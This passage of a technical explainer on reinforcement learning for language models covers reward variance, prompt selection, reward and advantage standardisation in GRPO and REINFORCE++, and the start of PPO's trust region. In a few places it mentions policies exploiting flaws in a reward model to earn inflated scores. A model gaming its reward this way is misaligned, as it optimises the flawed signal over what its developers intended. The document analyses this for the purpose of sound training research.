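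Here $L$ is the maximum response length in tokens, and $J$ measures how much the logits change when the weights change. The gradient is tiny whenever the reward variance is tiny, even if the average reward is very low. The same holds for PPO at the start of each iteration.

Their experiments used GPT-2 and T5, with rewards from task metrics such as text overlap or from a sentiment classifier, not from preferences. In three of seven datasets, many prompts had almost no reward variance and a low average reward, and reinforcement learning barely raised the reward on those prompts. Using Adam didn't fix this, and neither did raising the learning rate or the sampling temperature. Training the model to imitate demonstrations first did help, because the policy then produced responses that differed in reward. On some datasets, demonstrations for 1% of the prompts were enough for reinforcement learning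 to reach 96% of the reward it reached with demonstrations for all of them.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, turned this into a theorem about training time in RLHF. They write reward variance as

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi_\theta}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

which shows that it depends on the policy as well as the reward model. A brilliant response with a very high reward adds almost nothing to the variance if the policy almost never gives it.

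Let $t_\gamma$ be the time until the average reward on some prompt has risen by $\gamma$. This can be the reward used for training or any other reward, including the true one. Then

$$t_\gamma \ge \frac{\min\{1 - e^{-\gamma/9},\; 1 - e^{-7/(3\beta)}\}}{8L^2J^2}\; \Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}[r_{\text{RM}}(x,y)]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

where $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the learned reward and the average runs over the training prompts. If the average reward variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum training time rises by a factor of 10. No term for accuracy appears in the bound.

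The proof starts from the bound on the gradient and splits the responses into those whose rewards lie within a threshold $c$ of the prompt's average and those further away. A constant reward gives zero gradient, so the nearby responses contribute at most $2LJc$. By Chebyshev's inequality, the distant responses have a total probability of at most $\mathrm{Var}/c^2$, so they contribute at most $4LJ\,\mathrm{Var}/c^2$. Setting $c = \mathrm{Var}^{1/3}$ and adding the two contributions gives the bound of $6LJ\,\mathrm{Var}^{1/3}$.

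A gradient that starts small could still grow quickly, so the proof also has to limit its growth. Let $V$ be the average variance of the reward with the KL penalty included. Razin and colleagues show that

$$\frac{dV}{dt} \le 24L^2J^2\,V^{4/3}$$

Solving this inequality shows that $V$ can't grow without bound before time $1/(8L^2J^2V_0^{1/3})$, where $V_0$ is its starting value. Until shortly before then, the weights have hardly moved, so the average of any reward function can't have changed much.

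The theorem assumes exact gradients, infinitely small steps and no Adam. $J$ is the largest value reached during training, so the bound weakens if the network becomes much more sensitive to its weights. The bound shows how training time scales, but it is too loose to predict the time itself, since $8L^2$ alone is about 2 million for responses of 512 tokens. It is also only a lower bound on training time, so high reward variance doesn't guarantee fast training.

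Razin and colleagues also analyze a simplified policy that has a separate logit for every response. They conclude that this policy can learn arbitrarily slowly from a reward model that ranks every pair correctly, yet learn quickly from one that ranks almost every pair wrong. In the slow case, the scores are in the right order but all lie within a tiny interval. In the fast case, one good response gets a reward of 1 and all the others get rewards near 0, in the wrong order. Real reward models are never this extreme, but the construction shows that accuracy, the usual benchmark for reward models, doesn't measure everything that matters for policy training.

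### The experiments

To test this on real models, Razin and colleagues needed to know the true reward, so they used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judgement. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, varying how many of the training pairs came from the policy itself. A sixth was ArmoRM with its scores divided by 1,000 on half the prompts, which kept every ranking correct but removed nearly all the reward variance on those prompts. They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with RLOO, using two responses per prompt.

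They also rescaled each reward model so that its scores had a variance of 1 across all prompts and responses. Each reward variance they report is therefore the share of the total variance that lies within prompts, and the rest lies between prompts. The within-prompt share was 63% for the reward model trained entirely on the policy's own responses, 26% for ArmoRM and 11% for the shrunken ArmoRM.

The policy improved much more slowly with the shrunken model than with less accurate ones, which ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own responses correctly. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the imperfect reward models even raised the ArmoRM score faster than training on ArmoRM directly. That advantage didn't last, and with an imperfect reward model the score levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Accurate reward models also tended to keep the policy closer to its starting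 point for the same gain in true reward.

The table gives correlations across the reward models after one epoch. "True reward" means the score from the model that stood in for human judgement, and the last column averages reward variance with accuracy.

| Starting policy | Variance and training reward | Variance and true reward | Variance plus accuracy, and true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
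| Pythia 1B | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| Pythia 1B, different stand-in for human judgement | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| Pythia 1B, first fine-tuned on the reward models' data | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

Reward variance predicts fairly well how fast the training reward rises. For the true reward, the correlation is 0.83 in one setting and far weaker in the others. Each correlation was calculated from only six reward models, one of which the researchers built to have low variance.

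The explanation became less certain when Razin and colleagues rescaled the reward models again, so that all had the same average reward variance on the 1-billion-parameter policy. This made the theorem's bound the same for every reward model, yet the original variances still correlated at 0.94 with the rise in training reward. Something correlated with reward variance, such as how evenly the variance is spread over the prompts, probably explains part of the effect.

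A separate set of experiments used four public reward models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, on policies of about 1 to 3 billion. These are three of the 1-billion-parameter policies, with the rise in true reward:

| Reward model | Pythia 1B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 0.176 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 0.148 | 0.278 | 0.124 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 0.173 | 0.320 | 0.097 |
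| RM-Gemma-2B | 0.108 | 0.274 | 0.101 |

A different reward model produced the largest rise in true reward for each policy. On Pythia 1B, it was the one with the lowest reward variance of the four, although its lead was within the noise. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance and produced the largest rise in training reward for every policy, but it was also the least accurate and never produced the largest rise in true reward. So high reward variance speeds up learning of whatever the reward model rewards, including its mistakes.

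### Separation and noise

The arguments for reducing reward variance and for raising it are compatible because they concern different sources of variance. In the example with two styles of answer, the reward variance is 17, of which the real difference between the styles contributes 1 and the reward model's errors contribute 16. If the styles were worth +0.1 and −0.1, the reward variance would hardly change, at 16.01, but estimating the gradient equally well would take 6,400 responses instead of 64. Training needs real differences in value between the responses that the policy is likely to give, with little noise around them, but total reward variance adds the two together.

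Multiplying the rewards doesn't fix low reward variance. Multiplying by 10 raises the variance a hundredfold, but it enlarges the errors as much as the separation between rewards, so the policy needs just as many samples. Razin and colleagues scaled rewards up in preliminary experiments and saw no change in the trends. They suggest training reward models with a larger margin between better and worse responses, or sampling more responses per prompt, but they tested neither.

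*p1* (2026) measures the two parts separately in a related problem, where a policy learns to write system prompts (standing instructions to a model) and the reward is how well the model then does on tasks with checkable answers. The variance of that reward comes partly from real differences between system prompts and partly from luck in the sampled responses. On IFBench, a test of following instructions, real differences contributed more of the variance than luck did, and training worked. On AIME, a mathematics competition, luck contributed most of the variance, and training on all the 2024 questions brought no improvement. Training on one AIME question with large real differences did raise the reward. Across ten such questions, the gain rose roughly in line with the size of the real differences.

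### Choosing prompts by reward variance

If the policy learns nothing from prompts with no reward variance, the computing budget can go to other prompts. Most work on this approach uses verifiable rewards of 1 or 0. If the policy answers correctly with probability $p$, the reward variance is $p(1-p)$, which is largest at $p = 0.5$ and zero when every answer is right or every answer is wrong. *Where Groups Split* (2026) reports that large GRPO systems often use dynamic sampling, which discards groups with identical rewards and draws new ones.

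*Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) derives that the GRPO gradient is largest at a success rate of 0.5, under an approximation that leaves out clipping. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) proves that for rewards of +1 and −1, the gradient is at most a constant times the standard deviation $\sigma$ of a group's rewards, even though GRPO divides by $\sigma$. In a group of eight answers, $\sigma$ is 1 if four are correct and 0.66 if only one is, so this upper bound falls by a third. Discarding groups with no variance therefore captures much of the benefit, and carefully searching for prompts with success rates near 0.5 adds less than one might expect.

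Leng and colleagues search for prompts with high reward variance when training a model to solve mathematics problems with images. They score each prompt by $p(1-p)$ plus a measure of how varied the policy's reasoning is. They fill part of each batch with high-scoring prompts and the rest with random ones, and refresh the scores as the policy changes. To justify this method, they prove that the expected gain from one small step is at least proportional to reward variance. However, the proof assumes most of this result, namely that the squared gradient is at least a constant $c_{\min}$ times the reward variance. For a policy with a separate logit for every response, $c_{\min}$ can be about as small as the probability of a single response, so the guaranteed gain can be close to zero.

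*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) provides the best test of whether variance is the cause. It describes a filter that keeps prompts with a predicted success rate near 0.5. The filter raised the share of groups with both right and wrong answers by 8 to 19 percentage points in all twelve settings, so it should have helped in all of them if reward variance were what mattered. It brought a significant gain in four of the five settings where the candidate prompts were hard (average predicted success rate below 0.5) and in none of the seven where they were easier. On one small model, a filter aimed at 0.85 gained as much as the one aimed at 0.5, even though it left the share of mixed groups almost unchanged. The filter seems to have helped in these runs by making training easier when it was too hard.

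Selecting prompts by reward variance is riskier when the reward is a continuous score instead of a checker's verdict. Continuous scores almost never tie exactly, so every group of responses appears to contain a signal, even when the differences are tiny and may be only noise. *Direct Reasoning Optimization* (2025), which covers tasks without checkable answers, scores every prompt once before training by how much the model's certainty about individual tokens varies across responses, then keeps roughly the top 10%. The model learned better from a few hundred such prompts, while training on the unfiltered collection led to collapse.

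One can also select among the responses to a single prompt. For generative models that remove noise step by step, *Expand and Prune* (2025) starts with a large group of samples and keeps the subset whose rewards vary most. In its experiments, this could beat training on the full group. With a learned reward, though, large errors are most likely among the highest and lowest scores in a group, so a filter that keeps the extremes will keep many of those errors. Such a filter would have favoured RM-Gemma-2B over the three more accurate reward models.

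## How should a single reward be standardised?

Nearly every way of standardising a reward fits one formula:

$$\tilde r = \frac{r - m}{s + \epsilon}$$

Here $m$ is a mean, $s$ is a standard deviation and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The methods compute $m$ and $s$ from different sets of rewards: those for a fixed dataset, all those since training began, those in the current batch, or only those for responses to one prompt. The choice of $m$ mostly affects noise, since subtracting a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged. The choice of $s$ matters more because it can change how much weight each prompt gets and how strongly the KL penalty constrains the policy.

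### Statistics fixed before training

The simplest method computes $m$ and $s$ once, after reward-model training, and keeps them fixed. Ziegler and colleagues fixed both numbers this way, while Ouyang and colleagues only shifted the scores. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced an early OpenAI project on summarising Reddit posts in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. They also only shifted the scores, subtracting the reward model's average score for the human-written summaries so that those summaries averaged 0.

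Their reward models show how arbitrary the zero point is. They trained each size with four random seeds. At 2.8 billion parameters, the average validation score was 0.9, but it varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 2.4. The spread of the scores was much steadier, at 1.4 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Changing only the seed therefore moved the zero point by more than the spread of the scores themselves, while the scale stayed roughly the same. (Scale can still change with the length of training, which was the same for all of these models.)

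A baseline cancels a wrong zero point, but some training code also contains rewards that an engineer sets by hand. In this project, a summary that hits the length limit without an end-of-text token gets a reward of −1 instead of its score. This would be a severe penalty if ordinary summaries scored around 5, but a bonus if they scored around −5. Even after the shift, the rule can favour a summary that lacks the token. Huang and colleagues print a fine-tuned model's summary that their largest reward model scores at −3.4, and leaving out the end-of-text token would have raised its reward to −1.

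### Running and batch statistics

Fixed statistics go out of date as the policy changes. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* tests several alternatives on a learned reward. The policy was a 7-billion-parameter Chinese model fine-tuned on a million instructions. The reward model was trained on about 30,000 comparisons by professional annotators, and PPO used 20,000 helpfulness prompts and 8,000 harmlessness prompts. The baseline was the plain PPO run described earlier, in which the learned reward rose but the answers did not improve.

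Dividing each reward by a running standard deviation made no difference, and the policy drifted into the same fixed patterns. This is unsurprising, because an optimiser such as Adam already cancels most of the effect of scaling rewards by a constant.

Normalising and clipping worked better:

$$\tilde r = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{r - \bar r}{\sigma(r)},\, -\delta,\, \delta\right)$$

Clipping replaces any value above $\delta$ with $\delta$ and any value below $-\delta$ with $-\delta$. With $\delta = 0.3$, training was stable for a while, but KL divergence and perplexity kept rising, and the paper concludes that the policy would collapse in a longer run. Wider limits let the policy move further and reach a higher learned reward, but this did not mean that people would rate the answers higher.

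A limit of 0.3 is very tight. If the standardised scores followed a bell curve, about three quarters of them would be clipped to exactly 0.3 or −0.3, leaving little information beyond whether a response was above or below average. With a running mean, clipping can remove even that distinction. Suppose the average reward has risen steadily from 0 to 4, with a standard deviation of 1 around the average at every stage. The mean over the whole run is then 2 and the standard deviation is 1.53. Current responses with rewards of 3 and 5 are standardised to 0.65 and 1.96, but clipping turns both into 0.3, so the policy can no longer learn from the difference between them. Tight clipping may stabilise training partly by slowing learning.

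PPO can also standardise advantages, after the value function has made its predictions. *Secrets of RLHF* found that normalising and clipping advantages had a similar effect to clipping rewards but was harder to tune. Some combinations of these measures and clipping of the value function's loss interfered with one another, so the paper advises against stacking them. Its final recipe, PPO-max, standardises and clips rewards using a running mean and variance and adds a KL penalty, which was critical for longer training. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2024) nevertheless include both reward and advantage normalisation in *OpenRLHF*, a software framework for this kind of training, and compute the advantage statistics across all the machines in a run. They don't test either step separately.

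Standardising over a batch is also known as whitening. In the code that Huang and colleagues describe, reward whitening adds the mean back after dividing by the standard deviation, so rewards of 3 and 7 become 4 and 6. They trained policies with and without this step. The policies trained with it wrote shorter summaries, which GPT-3.5, acting as the judge, preferred less often. Among summaries of similar length, the two versions did about equally well, so whitening's main visible effect in these runs was on length, with no gain in quality.

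### Statistics for each prompt

Standardising rewards with batch statistics assumes that all prompts share one reward scale. The table below shows a batch of two prompts with two responses each. The middle columns use, in order, the mean and standard deviation of the whole batch and those of each prompt's responses (group normalisation, as in GRPO). The last column subtracts the prompt's mean but divides by a standard deviation for the whole batch.

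| Response | Reward | Batch mean, batch deviation | Group mean, group deviation | Group mean, batch deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, better | 8 | 1.53 | 1.00 | 1.37 |
| Prompt 1, worse | 4 | 0.24 | −1.00 | −1.37 |
| Prompt 2, better | 1 | −0.72 | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| Prompt 2, worse | 0 | −1.04 | −1.00 | −0.34 |

With batch statistics alone, the update raises the probability of both responses to prompt 1, including the worse one, and lowers the probability of both responses to prompt 2. This is the noise from between-prompt variance described earlier. Subtracting the group mean removes it. The last two columns differ only in how much weight each prompt gets.

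Group normalisation gives both prompts equal weight, which becomes a problem when the differences are tiny. Consider these groups of four rewards:

| Rewards | Group deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00, 1.00, 1.00, 1.01 | 0.0043 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 |
| 0, 0, 0, 10 | 4.33 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 9 | 3.81 | −0.60, −0.58, −0.55, 1.73 |

The first two groups produce the same advantages, although the reward gap is a thousand times larger in the second. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a lead of 10 means that labellers would almost certainly prefer the response, while a lead of 0.01 means that they would prefer it only 50.25% of the time. If the 0.01 is an error in the reward model, the policy still gets a full-sized update from it.

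In the last group, the outlier of 9 inflates the standard deviation and nearly erases the differences among the other three rewards. After standardisation, the rewards of 0.1 and 0.3 are only 0.05 apart, whereas they would be 2.45 apart in a group containing only 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. If the reward model gave the 9 by mistake, that mistake also obscures three scores that may be right.

Normalised advantages stay bounded as a group's standard deviation approaches zero, although they are often said to "explode". They sum to zero and their squares average at most 1, so no advantage in a group of $N$ responses can exceed $\sqrt{N-1}$, which is 1.73 for four responses and 2.65 for eight. However, the factor that multiplies the reward differences grows without limit as the deviation shrinks, and it amplifies the reward model's errors too.

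Suppose the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 on every prompt. On half the prompts, the responses also differ in real quality, with a standard deviation of 1. On the other half, they are all equally good. Dividing each prompt's rewards by their standard deviation raises the second half's share of the average squared advantage from about 1% to 50%, and all of that share is noise. Averaging over a large batch will cancel much of this noise, but the batch has to be larger than it would be without the division.

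GRPO's division also makes the strength of its separate KL penalty vary from prompt to prompt, because dividing the reward by $s$ in effect multiplies $\beta$ by $s$. With $\beta = 0.05$, the effective penalty coefficient is 0.22 for the group with rewards of 0 and 10, but 0.0002 for the group with rewards of 1.00 and 1.01. The penalty is weakest where the reward contains the least information. Subtracting the KL penalty from the reward before standardising avoids this, because the division then scales both by the same factor.

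### Difficulty bias

With a verifiable reward of 0 or 1, the reward has no arbitrary scale for the division to correct. But the division still changes the objective. If the policy answers a question correctly with probability $p$, the group's deviation is about $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ when the group is large. The average gradient for that question is then

$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\big)$$

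so training maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of the average success rate. The factor in front of $\nabla p$ is 2 when $p$ is 0.5, 3.3 when it is 0.1 or 0.9, and 10 when it is 0.01 or 0.99. A gain of one percentage point therefore counts five times as much on a question that the policy almost always or almost never answers correctly as on one that it answers correctly half the time. This is the difficulty bias for which Dr. GRPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, drops the division.

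The bias is milder in practice than the formula suggests. In a group of eight answers with at least one right and one wrong, the deviation can't fall below 0.33, so the factor can't exceed about 3. Questions with a success rate near 50% also usually still have the largest gradients after the division. For a policy with a single weight, as in the first section's example, $\nabla p$ is $p(1-p)$. The gradient at 50% is then 25 times the gradient at 1%, and the division reduces that ratio to 5.

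If only the average success rate matters, the extra weight is a distortion. Someone who wants more progress on hard questions might welcome it, but the division gives the same boost to questions the policy has nearly mastered. With a learned reward, the division boosts the prompts with the smallest spread of scores, which aren't necessarily hard or easy. The reward model may just be unable to distinguish between the responses to them.

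### A collapse that ended when the division was removed

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AMDKernelVault*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to write kernels, the small programs that run on graphics chips. A checker compiled and ran each kernel to compute its reward. The reward was 0.4 for compiling, another 1.0 for correct output, and a speed bonus of $0.375\,(\log_2 u)^2$, capped at 1.5, for a kernel $u$ times as fast as the original code. Training collapsed with ordinary group normalisation, and the collapse ended when Liu and colleagues stopped dividing by the group's standard deviation and used only $r - \bar r$.

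This reward shows how the division can amplify trivial differences even when a checker supplies the scores. The table applies it to groups of four kernels:

| Group | Rewards | Best kernel's advantage with division | Without division |
|---|---|---|---|
| One compiles, the rest fail | 0, 0, 0, 0.4 | 1.73 | 0.30 |
| One is correct, the rest fail | 0, 0, 0, 1.4 | 1.73 | 1.05 |
| All are correct, one is 5% faster | 1.4, 1.4, 1.4, 1.402 | 1.73 | 0.001 |

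A 5% difference in speed could easily be measurement error, but with the division it produces as large an advantage as being the only correct kernel in a group. Groups with such small differences were probably common early in training, because the schedule began with easy kernels, and Liu and colleagues note that the rewards in those batches cluster around 1.4.

They give two explanations for the collapse, but only one is plausible, which is that dividing by a small deviation turned small differences into large, unstable gradients. They also report advantages of about $10^{-8}$ with the division, compared with about 0.5 without it. If the rewards in a group differ, division can't shrink the advantages to that size unless the deviation is far smaller than $\epsilon$. Both formulas give zero if all the rewards are identical.

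Identical rewards were a problem in this project, which the partial credit addressed. With a success rate of 6%, a group of eight responses has a 61% chance of containing no correct kernel. If rewards were only 0 or 1, every response in such a group would have an advantage of zero, but the 0.4 for compiling creates some differences. Liu and colleagues publish no curves for the collapsed run and no benchmark score for a version that differs only in the division. The run is a useful warning, but it is weak evidence of how often the division causes collapse elsewhere.

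### Dividing by a batch-wide deviation

One can keep the group mean and still avoid a separate divisor for every prompt. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE++*, propose two versions of this idea. The basic version can work with a single response per prompt. It subtracts the KL penalty from the reward and standardises the result over the whole batch, which typically holds about a thousand responses. The version with a baseline samples several responses per prompt and takes two steps:

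$$A'_i = r_i - \bar r_{\text{group}}, \qquad A_i = \frac{A'_i - \mathrm{mean}_{\text{batch}}(A')}{\mathrm{std}_{\text{batch}}(A') + \epsilon}$$

The last column of the table with two prompts shows this. All prompts in the batch share one divisor, so a larger gap in reward still gives a larger advantage.

Hu and colleagues support the change with a proof that group normalisation is biased. They model each reward as a true average plus an independent, normally distributed deviation $\varepsilon_i$ with variance $\sigma^2$. Given one response's deviation, the expected squared divisor for a group of $N$ is

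$$\mathbb{E}[D^2 \mid \varepsilon_i] = \frac{N-1}{N^2}\big(\varepsilon_i^2 + (N-1)\sigma^2\big)$$

The divisor therefore grows with the response's own deviation. In a group of four, it is about $0.75\sigma$ for an average response and $1.5\sigma$ for one three standard deviations from the mean. Group normalisation thus roughly halves the exceptional response's advantage compared with a fixed divisor. In a batch of a thousand, this effect is almost absent.

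The proof is correct, but "biased" overstates its result. Under its definition, an estimate is unbiased if the expected advantage equals $\varepsilon_i$. A batch-wide divisor also fails this test, because it gives roughly $\varepsilon_i/\sigma$, but this is harmless because one constant for the whole batch only changes the length of the step. Group normalisation differs because it shrinks exceptional scores and uses a different divisor for each prompt. Shrinking exceptional scores might even be an advantage when the reward model is noisy.

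They also object, less convincingly, that group normalisation rewards a response for beating others to the same prompt and not for being good globally. But scores from a reward model trained on comparisons aren't comparable across prompts, and a policy gradient couldn't use such a comparison anyway, so a response can only be good here relative to others to the same prompt.

The experiment with a learned reward is closer than the paper's title implies. Hu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 20,000 prompts, using a Bradley–Terry reward model that had learned from about 700,000 human comparisons. They scored the results on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark:

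| Method | Responses per prompt | Divisor | Score | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE++ | 1 | Batch deviation | 46.7 | 832 |
| GRPO | 4 | Group deviation | 46.8 | 860 |
| RLOO | 4 | None | 44.6 | 866 |
| ReMax | 1, plus 1 as a baseline | None | 45.1 | 805 |

(ReMax's baseline is the reward for the response the policy gives when it always picks the likeliest next token.) REINFORCE++ and GRPO tied. GRPO's learned reward rose faster, but so did its KL divergence. Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that GRPO was exploiting the reward model. They may be right, but the two methods also differ in the number of responses per prompt and in how they apply the KL penalty, so we can't tell from the curves whether the divisor was responsible.

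RLOO's result is harder to reconcile with the argument against group normalisation. RLOO doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, so it should have beaten GRPO if that division did serious harm here, but it scored 2.2 points lower. The two methods also differ in other ways, such as PPO's clipping, so this doesn't prove that the division helped. Among these experiments, it is still the closest to a direct comparison using a learned reward, and it favours keeping the division.

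The evidence for a batch-wide standard deviation is stronger with verifiable rewards. When a 7-billion-parameter model learned to solve mathematics problems with Python tools, the version with a baseline averaged 24.1% over five competition benchmarks and scored highest on four of them. GRPO averaged 22.6% and PPO 21.9%. The comparison with GRPO is the fairest of the tests because both methods subtract a group mean, although the version with a baseline also changes the formula for the KL penalty.

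Other comparisons point the same way, but they change more than the divisor, because the basic version of REINFORCE++ doesn't subtract a group mean. On logic puzzles, it averaged 62.1 against GRPO's 55.7. After training on only 30 competition questions, GRPO solved 95% of them but none of the next year's questions on the first attempt, while REINFORCE++ solved 71% of the training questions and 2.5% of the new ones. That gain on the new questions is small, but with 16 attempts REINFORCE++ reached 40% and GRPO 0.4%. When Hu and colleagues trained on a normal-sized mathematics dataset, the differences shrank to a point or two, and GRPO was ahead on the benchmark closest to the training data.

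Hu and colleagues also cite ScaleRL, a much larger comparison by another group that used 16,000 GPU-hours and found batch-level normalisation "slightly superior" to prompt-level normalisation in efficiency and final performance. The rest of this evidence also fits a slight advantage better than a fundamental instability in group normalisation.

Dividing by a batch-wide standard deviation requires the rewards in the batch to have similar scales. Suppose a checker scores half the prompts, giving rewards with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a learned reward model scores the other half, giving rewards with a standard deviation of 5. After the group means are subtracted, the pooled standard deviation is 3.6. Typical advantages are then 0.14 on the checker's prompts and 1.41 on the others, so the learned reward dominates the update. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) avoid mixed batches in *Nemotron-Cascade*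 by training on one domain at a time, starting with human preferences, then instruction following, mathematics and code. They train this way mainly because the domains need different response lengths, checking times and settings, but it also means that each batch's statistics come from only one kind of task.

### Bounding extreme scores

Standardisation gives typical scores a known size but does not stop the reward model from producing extreme ones. In *Secrets of RLHF*, the distribution of learned rewards kept its shape while training was stable and grew a long tail after training collapsed. The highest scores are especially suspect because a policy that has found a flaw in the reward model will tend to receive them.

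Clipping gives every score beyond the limit the same value, so training no longer favours the higher ones. The hyperbolic tangent, $\tanh(z)$, flattens gradually and preserves their order. It maps standardised scores of 0.5, 1, 3 and 10 to 0.46, 0.76, 0.995 and 1.000. An increase from 0.5 to 1 therefore adds 0.30, while an increase from 3 to 10 adds only 0.005.

A sigmoid has the same shape but ranges from 0 to 1, and it has a natural interpretation for Bradley–Terry rewards. Choose a fixed comparison response $y_0$ for each prompt and use

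$$\tilde r(x,y) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_0)\big)$$

This is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a labeller would prefer $y$ to $y_0$. The subtraction cancels any constant added to all of the prompt's scores. The sigmoid adds little reward for extending an already large lead, so increasing the lead over $y_0$ from 5 to 10 raises the reward only from 0.993 to 0.99995.

Bounded rewards barely distinguish between responses once the policy's responses score far above $y_0$. If two responses score 5 and 7 points above $y_0$, their rewards are 0.993 and 0.999. A labeller would prefer the second to the first 88% of the time, yet the rewards differ by only 0.006. With so little variance in the reward, the policy has little to learn from until someone chooses a better $y_0$.

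Bounding rewards before group normalisation keeps an outlier from hiding the differences between the other rewards, but it does not stop normalisation from magnifying tiny differences. Applying tanh to the rewards 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 9 before normalising them changes the advantages to −0.84, −0.56, −0.30 and 1.70, which widens the gap between the lowest and third-lowest from 0.05 to 0.54. Applying tanh to 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 and 1.01 still leaves the advantages at −0.58 for the first three and 1.73 for the last, because dividing by the group's standard deviation enlarges the small gap that remains.

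A larger $\epsilon$ solves that second problem. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the best response in the group with a gap of 0.01 gets an advantage of 0.07, while the best response in the group with a gap of 10 still gets 1.69. The constant is then the spread below which the engineer doesn't trust the reward, so a reward model's typical error would be a sensible value. The usual $\epsilon$, often around $10^{-8}$, is far too small to have this effect.

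### Which rewards need the division

The best reason to divide by the group deviation is that reward scales can vary between prompts for reasons unrelated to quality. In *SafeDiffusion-R1*, Kumar, Deria and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator Stable Diffusion to avoid unsafe pictures. Their reward came from HPSv2, a model of human preferences that scores how well an image matches a text. For unsafe prompts, they first shifted the text's representation towards safe concepts. They argue that rewards for unsafe prompts are usually larger and more variable than rewards for harmless ones, so ordinary updates would overcorrect and damage unrelated abilities. Group normalisation prevents the unsafe prompts from dominating. The share of inappropriate images on a standard test fell from 48.9% to 18.1%, and the model also got better at following complex prompts. But they didn't train a version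 without the division, so the modified reward may account for all of the improvement.

The same argument applies to language models, because Xie and colleagues' analysis implies that a reward model can score two responses further apart for a difference in tone than for a logical error. Group normalisation corrects this when the distortion affects all of a prompt's responses alike, but not when a group contains both kinds of difference. It also discards the overall size of the gaps, information that seemed to help REBEL.

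Dividing by the group's standard deviation has little justification for verifiable rewards of 0 or 1. Their scale is already the same for every prompt, so the division only adds difficulty bias. Subtracting the group mean is enough, and dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch can then keep the size of the updates steady. The same applies to graded checker rewards such as kernel speed, where small differences may be measurement errors.

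A learned reward from a single reward model usually needs to be divided by some measure of scale, because otherwise a KL coefficient chosen for one reward model won't suit the next. A running or batch-wide standard deviation, computed after subtracting the group mean, sets the scale without magnifying tiny differences between scores, and a loose bound limits extreme scores. If the spread of scores differs widely between prompts for no good reason, dividing by the group standard deviation becomes reasonable, preferably after adding an $\epsilon$ close to the reward model's typical error. With only one response per prompt, there are no group statistics, so the options are fixed, running or batch statistics, with a value function or a large batch to compensate for differences between prompts.

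## What does a trust region guarantee, and how does PPO approximate it?

Standardising rewards fixes the size of the advantages but doesn't determine how far the policy should move. The policy gradient only gives the direction in which a small change raises the expected reward fastest. After a larger change, the samples become a poor guide because they came from the old policy, while the expected reward now depends on what the new one generates.

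Training code usually makes this problem worse by reusing samples. Generating responses is slow, so engineers generate a large batch and take several gradient steps on it, but only the first step uses samples from the current policy. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), which introduced PPO, reports that repeated steps of the plain policy gradient on the same samples often cause "destructively large policy updates". A trust region is the set of policies close enough to the sampling policy for the estimated improvement to be reliable.

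### Old samples, new policy

Write $\mu$ for the policy that generated the samples, $\pi$ for the updated one and $J$ for expected reward. The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and $V^\mu(s_t)$ is the expected reward if $\mu$ finishes the response from there. A token's advantage is the change it makes to that expectation:

$$A^\mu(s_t, y_t) = V^\mu(s_{t+1}) - V^\mu(s_t)$$

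After the last token, the actual reward $R(y)$ takes the place of $V^\mu(s_{t+1})$. If you add up the advantages along a response, the intermediate values cancel and leave $R(y) - V^\mu(x)$. Averaging this over responses from $\pi$ gives the performance-difference identity, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002:

$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_t A^\mu(s_t, y_t)\Big]$$

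The identity is exact, but it averages over responses from $\pi$, which nobody has sampled yet. Weighting each old sample by the probability ratio $\rho_t = \pi(y_t \mid s_t)/\mu(y_t \mid s_t)$ corrects for the choice of the current token. Correcting for all the earlier tokens as well would take a product of hundreds of ratios, which is far too noisy. The surrogate objective leaves that second correction out:

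$$L_\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\Big[\sum_t \rho_t\, A^\mu(s_t, y_t)\Big]$$

The surrogate estimates the improvement as if the new policy $\pi$ chose each token but the old policy $\mu$ had generated everything before it. The surrogate and its gradient are exact when $\pi = \mu$, and error appears as the policies move apart.

Suppose a response has two sentences, and the policy puts a warning in each one independently with probability $p$. The reward is −1 for no warning, 1 for one warning and 0 for two, because the second is redundant. At $p = 0.5$ the expected reward is 0.25, and adding a warning to either sentence helps on average, because it gains 2 when the other sentence lacks one and loses 1 when the other has one. If $p$ rises by $d$, the surrogate predicts an improvement of $d$, but the true improvement is $d - 3d^2$. If the policy moves to always writing both warnings, the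 surrogate predicts a rise from 0.25 to 0.75, but the expected reward falls to 0.

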